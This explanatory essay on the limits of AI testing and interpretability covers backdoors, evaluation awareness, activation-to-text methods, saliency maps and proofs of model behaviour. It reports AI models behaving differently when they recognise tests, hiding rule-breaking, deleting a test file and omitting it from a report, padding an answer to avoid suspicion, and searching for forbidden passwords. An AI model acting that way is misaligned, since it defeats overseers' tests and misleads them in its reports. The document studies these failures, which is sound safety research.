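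Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for some kinds of misuse. To judge whether criminals could use a model to do harm, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at getting results from it. Evaluators may have a version without safety training, or be able to train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights. When a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outperform, and the model may use abilities that nobody managed to bring out.

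Failing to bring out an ability in a model does not prove that the model lacks it, but it can be good evidence. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If their methods would reveal the ability 90% of the time when it is present, one failed attempt lowers that chance to about 9%. If their methods would reveal it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the evaluators are at bringing out abilities, which they can estimate by testing models whose abilities they already know. These estimates are less reliable for abilities that no earlier model had.

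Jones and colleagues' later work weakens the claim a little, because they used test results to predict behaviour that the tests had not yet produced. But their forecast applies to one model, used in one way. If they had forecast GPT-4 Turbo's performance from tests with the original tools, their method would not have accounted for the invention of Naptime. Their results are compatible with the central point that tests can establish limits on what a model is likely to do under known conditions much better than on what it could do under improved ones.

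### Faults that someone has hidden

Testing may never find some faults. A backdoor is a fault that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave only when an input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that testers can't detect from the model's outputs. A bank that hired an outside company to train its lending model could test the model for years without discovering that applicants who knew the signal would always get a loan.

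The theorem depends on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. A tester with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor. The theorem also assumes that someone planted the backdoor deliberately. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such well-hidden faults by accident, so someone who trains a model herself with tools she trusts has less reason to worry than someone who gets it from a stranger.

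Inspecting a model's internals can also miss backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain training methods, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the full model and its training data. The trainer can follow the prescribed method and use the prescribed data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The proof doesn't establish that large language models can contain backdoors of this kind, but it rules out any general guarantee that people who can inspect every weight will find every fault.

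A developer may be able to remove a fault without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Surgeons similarly sterilise instruments without first checking each one for bacteria.

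## What happens to tests when a model recognises them

A test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model would act the same way during the test as in real use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass, whatever it does elsewhere. A model that recognises tests could therefore behave like one with a backdoor, even if nobody planted one, because any difference between tests and real use could act as the secret signal.

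Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." It may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its activations. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him to stay in service. A refusal is good evidence of how the model would treat a real engineer if it treats the scenario as real. The refusal proves little if the model treats Kyle as fictional, because even a model with harmful aims would gain nothing by blackmailing him and would reveal those aims.

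Recognition also reduces the value of a long run of passed tests. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but it recognised 9,000 of them and would have passed those whatever its usual tendencies. Only the other 1,000 are informative, so by the rule of three the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. The higher bound still assumes that the 1,000 are a fair sample of real use. A staged blackmail plot is probably easier to recognise than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so the informative tests may include few or no high-stakes situations.

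### How well models tell tests from real use

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 before its release in July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces the findings. The institute wanted to know whether models working as research agents would sabotage AI safety research. It also measured how well they could distinguish records of real use from artificial reproductions of those records. When it presented the material in pairs, so that guessing would be right half the time, the models scored as follows:

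| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% |

Opus 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test unless asked. It did so in 9.8% of runs of the main sabotage evaluation and 2.8% of runs of a second version, which made it continue work where the sabotage had already begun.

A side-by-side comparison is easier than spotting a single test in the middle of a task, so the 95% measures what Opus 5 can do when asked, not how often it recognises tests in practice.

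What a model writes is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Opus 5 may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many and mentioned fewer. Anthropic had already described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". To tell which explanation is right, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

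### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 a group at Anthropic published a method for getting such evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that translates activations into ordinary sentences. It works on h, the list of activations at one layer of the model and one point in a text:

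1. Researchers make three copies of a model. They leave the first unchanged and record h from it.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed instruction with a gap in it. The researchers insert h into the gap, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activations.
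4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, which someone has to name, the result is text that anyone can read.

The researchers measure success with

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

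The score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that rebuilds activations well but is meaningless to people. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of what a language model might be attending to at each point in a text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even as the score improved.

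The researchers also looked for a hidden code in the finished descriptions. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, which would have broken a code that relied on exact wording or order. The reconstructor did only slightly worse each time.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affects what the model writes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some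 of the altered lines made little sense.

### How often models recognise tests without mentioning it

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, even though the model never mentioned being tested. It was below 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

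To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random points in each of the model's responses and generated a description for each point. An automated grader then checked each description for references to a test. If any of the 50 contained one, the whole response counted as showing test awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

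The percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 points. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, about 26% of responses would still count as aware. The SWE-bench Verified figure therefore doesn't mean that the model represented a test throughout a quarter of the problems. The low rate in real conversations is more informative, because a grader that often raised false alarms would have flagged many of those too.

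Of 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. The exception was the blackmail test, where the model mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. Its responses ran to thousands of words, and the 50 points often fell outside the few sentences where it voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions taken right next to those sentences didn't reflect the suspicion, so the method can also miss awareness that the model states outright.

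Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made three comparisons in which the true rate should change in a known direction:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was generally higher in tests, and it stayed low even in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful requests, which can look like safety tests.
- **Changes to activations.** Adding a pattern linked to tests raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
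- **More realistic wording.** Claude rewrote a formal chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Across 11 evaluations, rewording of this kind lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The second comparison is partly circular. If researchers add a pattern that represents a test and the verbaliser then describes a test, they have shown that the verbaliser can read the pattern, but not that the pattern was there before they added it.

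The researchers acknowledge that all three results also leave a harder problem unresolved. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model and could draw conclusions that aren't in the activations. If the activations represented only "multiple-choice chemistry question", the verbaliser might infer that the question came from a test, because such questions usually do. The researchers speculate that this is less likely than it would be if they asked the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, because the verbaliser receives the activations from one point and not the whole conversation.

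The descriptions also contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Another named a particular historical source when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several points rather than appearing once. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they have no equivalent way to check claims about what the model was doing internally.

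The researchers therefore use the rates to compare tests, and don't claim that a rate of 20% means the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it reads. The researchers consider it impractical to use at every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They use it mainly to suggest explanations that other methods can check, and it has also helped auditors find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model.

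### What Mythos Preview's written reasoning left out

Anthropic had used an earlier version of the method on Claude Mythos Preview, along with sparse autoencoders and probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) describes several cases in which the model's internals contained something missing from its written reasoning.

In one training task, the model had to work without macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. It used macros anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True", which had no effect, at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about grading, but in the descriptions of its activations, the line was described as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

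In another task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test. Its written reasoning included the argument that removing a file was different from modifying one, and its final report didn't mention the deletion. Descriptions at about 10% of the points in the transcript referred to a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The sparse autoencoder picked up a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn one. Anthropic didn't test whether these representations affected the model's behavior in either task.

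The model's written reasoning was sometimes enough to reveal the problem. In a third case, the model accidentally saw the answer to a question it was supposed to work out. It submitted that answer but deliberately widened the margin of error, writing that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features linked to avoiding suspicion were active as it did so, but anyone who read the reasoning would have been suspicious without that evidence.

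Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness in its automated audit, in which another model stages scenarios and questions the model under study. Anthropic excluded scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. About 7.6% of the studied model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from staff's real coding sessions (about 0.3%) showed any such awareness.

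In one audit scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a customer tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real. But the description of its activations read "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The refusal was right either way, but if the model treated the request as staged, it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a real buyer.

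Unspoken awareness was most common when the model faced a shutdown, had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes situation, or came across dangerous or unethical information. Developers most need the model to treat these scenarios as real. However, Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores between these scenarios and the others. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the written descriptions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

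### Suppressing the representation of a test

If recognising a test makes a model behave better, weakening its internal representation of a test should make it behave worse. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview. Researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts in which an AI agent recognises a test and on matching prompts in which it doesn't. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a pattern for recognising tests, which they weakened inside the model during the audit. They did the same with two related patterns, one for monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed.

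As a control, they repeated the procedure with pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with tests, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. If interfering with the model's activations in any way made it behave worse, the patterns from these pairs should have had a similar effect.

When the three test-related patterns were weakened, the model mentioned tests less often and showed moderately more misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in helping users who wanted to do harm. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the patterns weakened, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention.

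This is the most direct evidence that test results for Mythos Preview were somewhat too favourable, but it has another plausible explanation. Many of the staged requests were attempts at manipulation, and a pattern for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this person is trying to trick me". Weakening the first pattern could therefore make a model more trusting of harmful requests in real use as well as in tests. The sentences about trains can't rule this out, because they have nothing to do with trickery either.

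Another experiment in the same card shows how hard such results are to interpret, because the name of a feature didn't reliably predict what changing it would do. Anthropic examined a session in which the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't supposed to have. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search, because the model then did the task in an ordinary way. Strengthening the feature also stopped the search, because the model refused to go on.

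Anthropic examined Opus 5's internals in July with the published version of the method. An AI investigator searched transcripts that monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, for differences between the model's activations and its stated reasoning. The themes that came up most included tasks the model represented as graded and invented facts it represented as invented. Because the transcripts weren't a random sample, they don't show how common these were overall. This part of the card includes no experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's representation of a test.

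In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions of its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Its final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

Opus 5 also represented a grader in a session outside its training, while it used a tool it had been told not to use. If a model treats ordinary work as graded, its behaviour in tests and in use may be more alike than evaluation awareness alone would suggest. This similarity isn't necessarily good, because the model may be acting to satisfy an imagined grader at the user's expense.

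### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognition invalidates a test only if the model represents the situation as a test, that representation affects its behaviour, and the model would behave worse without it. The evidence is weaker for each successive condition. There is fairly good evidence that some recent models represent tests as tests without mentioning it. Only the suppression experiments directly test the other two conditions, and their effects were modest and depended on the kind of misbehaviour.

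A model can also recognise a test and behave as it would elsewhere. Recognising a coding problem from SWE-bench Verified might not change how a model solves it, so the 26% figure is less worrying than a similar figure would be for a test of sabotage.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, built the tools for reading them and decided which transcripts to publish. Claude models also did much of the translating, searching and grading, so they could all miss the same things. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are partly independent, but they were based on behaviour and couldn't detect what the models represented internally but didn't say. The institute says it can't be confident that good results on its tests reflect how a model behaves in use, since a model might recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

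### Making tests more realistic

Supporters of behavioural testing can reply that developers should make tests harder to recognise. The institute tried this, and it thinks Opus 5 rarely mentioned tests mostly because of its new methods for improving realism. But when asked, all the models it examined could still reliably tell its sabotage tests from records of real use. It thinks this is partly because the tests involved higher stakes than ordinary work. Better wording can't remove that clue, because a test of whether a model will sabotage research has to give the model a chance to do so.

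Developers can also build tests from real events. Anthropic built 163 audit scenarios for Opus 5 from real sessions that offered unusually good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. For Mythos Preview, it cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue from there. Everything up to that point was genuine, so the model had fewer signs of a test to notice. The method works best for situations that have already occurred, and a model's first chance to do something catastrophic may not resemble any of them.

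A model that misbehaved at random, but very rarely, could pass even a perfectly realistic test without recognising it. To see whether models could act at random this rarely, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts, Mythos Preview should have taken the action about 40 times. It did so 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to make random choices, and never when it had no help.

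Monitoring real use avoids the problem of models recognising tests, at least if the model doesn't behave differently when it expects monitoring. When Anthropic's own staff used Opus 5, monitors found it trying to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access to a service in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they checked. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing an aim of its own. Monitoring finds a failure only once the model has begun to act, so developers also need a way to stop the action before it does serious harm.

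## How far explanations of a model's internals can be trusted

In Anthropic's descriptions of activations, false statements about the text the model was reading were easy to catch. An explanation of what a model is computing is harder to check, and people may want three different things from it. Suppose researchers say an email filter blocks messages because a group of its neurons detects offers of money.

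- The explanation is faithful if the filter really uses those neurons in that way.
- It is complete if nothing else in the filter affects which messages it blocks.
- It holds on new inputs if the neurons do the same job for messages unlike those the researchers studied, such as messages in Polish.

An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, the neurons it identifies may really make the filter block offers of money, but it may omit a different group that blocks every message mentioning a certain political party.

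### How researchers test an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, explaining the clock-face network by saying "It adds and subtracts 12" is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

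Researchers test the steps in an explanation by changing the model's internals and watching the output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it adds the first two, holds that sum in certain neurons, and then adds the third. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. Then they repeat the first run, but replace those neurons' activations with the ones from the second. If the explanation is right, the neurons now hold 9 instead of 3, and the network should answer 12. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is a standard measure of faithfulness, and a perfect explanation scores 1.

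Another test checks whether the circuit, the part of the network that supposedly produces the behaviour, is enough to produce it alone. Researchers switch off everything else, usually by fixing it at zero or at its average value, and count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the whole model. This doesn't show whether the explanation is complete. To test that, researchers can remove the same pieces from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit fails but the model still produces the behaviour, something outside the circuit must be contributing to it.

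GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers found attention heads that supply the name, and backup heads that take over when someone switches the main ones off. A test that removes one head at a time can miss the backups, because they contribute little until another head fails.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

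A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the classifier's score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation modifies this calculation by discarding negative values as it works back through the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a classifier has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, with random values, starting at the output and working back until nothing it had learned was left. Maps from the simplest method and from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, did not. Maps from two other methods still showed the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation.

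The researchers also trained networks to memorise training images with shuffled labels. These networks scored over 95% on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some of their maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network, produced similar pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. It shows that the original test's results depend on the images used. In a modified test, each image contained several objects, but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those for a random network, so the method may be more useful than the original test suggested. But the paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so a map that looks sensible is weak evidence of faithfulness.

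### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied this method to Google's language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to events with a date, such as a dogfight on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, the ones that activated it most included descriptions of people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

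Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. The researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron, strongly activated a random combination of neurons, or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random combinations of neurons also seemed meaningful, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

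The researchers trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that score highest on almost any measure tend to resemble one another. Similarly, the ten northernmost buildings in a town may all be warehouses because the warehouses stand together, and in the next town they may all be schools, even though "north" means neither "warehouse" nor "school".

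Some directions in BERT's activations had a more stable meaning. Within a single collection, for 23–30% of the word-neuron pairs examined, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. For 7.4% of pairs, the frequency changed steadily in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. The paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets, which would catch this error only if one of them contained the kind of text on which the interpretation fails.

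### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a task with a measurable result, detecting harmful user requests even when they contained a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's rules). The team predicted that readable features would help with unfamiliar inputs. This was plausible because a classifier limited to a few recognisable concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

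One study used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to compare classifiers built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It trained them on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some test requests looked harmful but only asked for a harmless change to the text, such as putting it in capitals.

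The probe scored 0.999 on the new requests, by the same measure Caruana's team used for its pneumonia models. The best single feature did worse, even after the researchers trained the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations. Classifiers that used five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but still did worse than the probe on new ones. The autoencoders had also lost relevant information, since a probe trained on the rebuilt activations did slightly worse than one trained on the originals, and the difference was larger on new requests.

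The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find similar flaws, and that adding autoencoders to other methods did not consistently improve classification.

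Sam Marks objected that the experiment had tested a different claim, that classifiers handle new inputs better when they depend on only a few concepts. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, which divided activations into understandable concepts and left nothing out, might not produce a classifier that handled new inputs better. A team member replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concept.

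Marks is right that a poor detector doesn't prove that the features are unfaithful. Harmful intent might not be a single concept in the model, and the probe might succeed by combining dozens of concepts. But the result is a reason not to trust a feature just because its name fits the task. It also shows that detection doesn't require understanding, since the team learned almost nothing from the method that worked best about how the model recognised harmful requests.

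### Many explanations for one network

People who look for the mechanism behind a behaviour usually assume that there is only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check separately for the two cases where only one input is 1, and accept either.

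The researchers first searched for circuits that still gave all the right answers with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid assignments each, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also started with two possible methods of computing XOR and searched the network for neurons that carried out the steps. Both methods passed the swapping test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the neurons. The tests therefore did not identify which method the network used or where in the network it took place.

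The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with methods. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

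Many of these explanations are near-duplicates that place the same method in different neurons, and nobody has done an equivalent count for a large language model. Even so, the result weakens the argument that understanding a model lets researchers predict its behaviour in untested situations. To predict behaviour this way, they need to know which mechanism is present. If several mechanisms pass every test researchers can run, their predictions may be no better than those of a tester with a list of correct answers.

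Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can accept any explanation that lets them do so, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants the true mechanism needs stricter tests. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. A more promising test is completeness, which would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and give causal grounds for leaving any part out.

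### Stricter tests of new inputs

Recent work can test some explanations on whole ranges of inputs instead of a sample. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, began by rewording sentences and checking which autoencoder features stayed active. In one example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen related to "culture" in the biological sense. After a small change of wording, the strongest features related to workplace culture instead. An auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

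Researchers compared the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after each change to a sentence's wording. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap corresponded to about 11 of the 20 features for GPT-2 and 17 or 18 for Gemma 2 2B. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to about 5 features for GPT-2 and 14 for Gemma. Other rewordings could reduce it further.

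A change of features isn't always a mistake by the autoencoder, because the model itself may process the two sentences differently. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how well the autoencoder matched the model. For a chosen limit δ, they tried to prove that

every entry of h − ĥ lies between −δ and δ

where h is the model's activations and ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction, for every h in a region around the original sentence. The region includes the activations from the rewordings and everything between them, so a proof covers infinitely many points that nobody has tested individually.

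They then retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders with this goal. The largest error they couldn't rule out shrank by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer features, which makes it easier to read. They could still prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording, and the proof didn't settle what would happen to the others. The retrained autoencoder represents the model more faithfully, but the model itself is sensitive to wording. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, because current methods can't follow a range of inputs through the whole model.

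*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about one input to nearby inputs in models up to about the size of GPT-2. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks guarantees for circuits that a program finds. These methods reduce the risk that an explanation fits only the examples researchers chose, but the models are tiny by current standards.

### Why it is hard to show that something is absent

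To rule out a deceptive mechanism, researchers have to account for everything in the network that could produce one.

An explanation that reproduced 99% of a model's answers to a million requests would be far better than anything researchers have achieved for a large model, but it would leave 10,000 answers unexplained. If the model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests, all ten dangerous answers could be among the unexplained ones, and no one could tell from an average score. Hendrycks and Hiscott made the related point that short explanations tend to leave out unusual cases.

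The part of a model that an explanation leaves out may not be a random sample of the model. Researchers usually develop an explanation on common inputs, then delete everything it leaves out and measure how much performance remains. A mechanism that operates only on rare inputs contributes almost nothing to that measure, so researchers could delete it, see no loss, and conclude that it didn't matter.

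Better sampling helps only up to a point. By the rule of three, n independent tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rare failure by explaining the network, researchers need an argument that covers every relevant input, including ones they haven't tested.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) constructed arguments of this kind for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each model received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to name the largest. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of them.

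Testing the model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but the proof is long, and for lists of 20 numbers it would be infeasible. The researchers used an explanation of the model to find a shorter calculation that gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Each model has a single attention head, which divides its attention among the four numbers. The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. It then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to the attention they receive, so the model usually outputs the largest. The order of the list and a separate path that bypasses the attention head both have almost no effect.

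The intermediate proof uses how the model's parts fit together. For example, given the list 50, 12, 30, 7, the model must answer 50 if it does so for certain simpler lists, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, because the head mixes the numbers in proportion to attention. The calculation therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the least favourable order for each list, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

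The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. Because attention depends mostly on a number's size, the calculation can treat all numbers that are small enough as one group and assume the worst case in that group. It can also replace a large table of attention values with a single pattern and add an allowance for the error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
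| Try every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's structure | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The bottom two rows show most clearly how understanding the model helps. The cruder method takes the worst case of two quantities separately, even when the two worst cases can't occur together. The better method relies on some parts of the model barely changing from list to list. It treats their average as known and assumes the worst only about the small deviations from it. This roughly doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

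The proofs also measure faithfulness. For proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when the single attention pattern more closely matched a model's real attention values. An explanation that merely sounded plausible would produce a poor guarantee, because the calculation has to allow for everything the explanation gets wrong.

Even a good guarantee may be too weak for safety. A proven minimum accuracy of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists unproved, although the models got only about 13,000 wrong. The proof doesn't show which of the unproved lists are failures. Nobody has defined a harmless conversation as clearly as the task of naming the largest number in a list.

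### Why the proofs are hard to scale

Gross and colleagues had to write the proofs by hand for a particular task and type of model. More seriously, small unexplained errors grow when a calculation assumes they combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers approximated each of four components of the attention calculation separately, the actual error was small, but the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, and the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero.

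The same thing happens from layer to layer. Suppose each layer can at most double any error it receives, and the explanation adds a new error of 0.01 at every layer. After 10 layers, the total could be as much as 10.23. After 20, it could be more than 10,000. The real errors may largely cancel out, but researchers can't rely on that in a proof unless they know why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest replacing some worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, though these would give less assurance against rare failures.

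*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes, which avoids writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time, because a proof that considers one feature at a time leaves out their combined effect.

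The researchers trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, with a penalty on this overlap. The strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as before. This made a simple calculation more accurate. The procedure gave informative limits on the error within a single layer of one type, but the limits for the whole model were still too loose to guarantee anything.

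### Building models that people can understand

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the difficulty of explaining opaque models is a reason not to use them for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. If a court uses a model and the explanation agrees with it 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one defendant in ten.

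Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if a person meets any of these conditions:

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- more than three previous offences at any age.

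On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check whether the court applied them correctly and argue that they are unfair.

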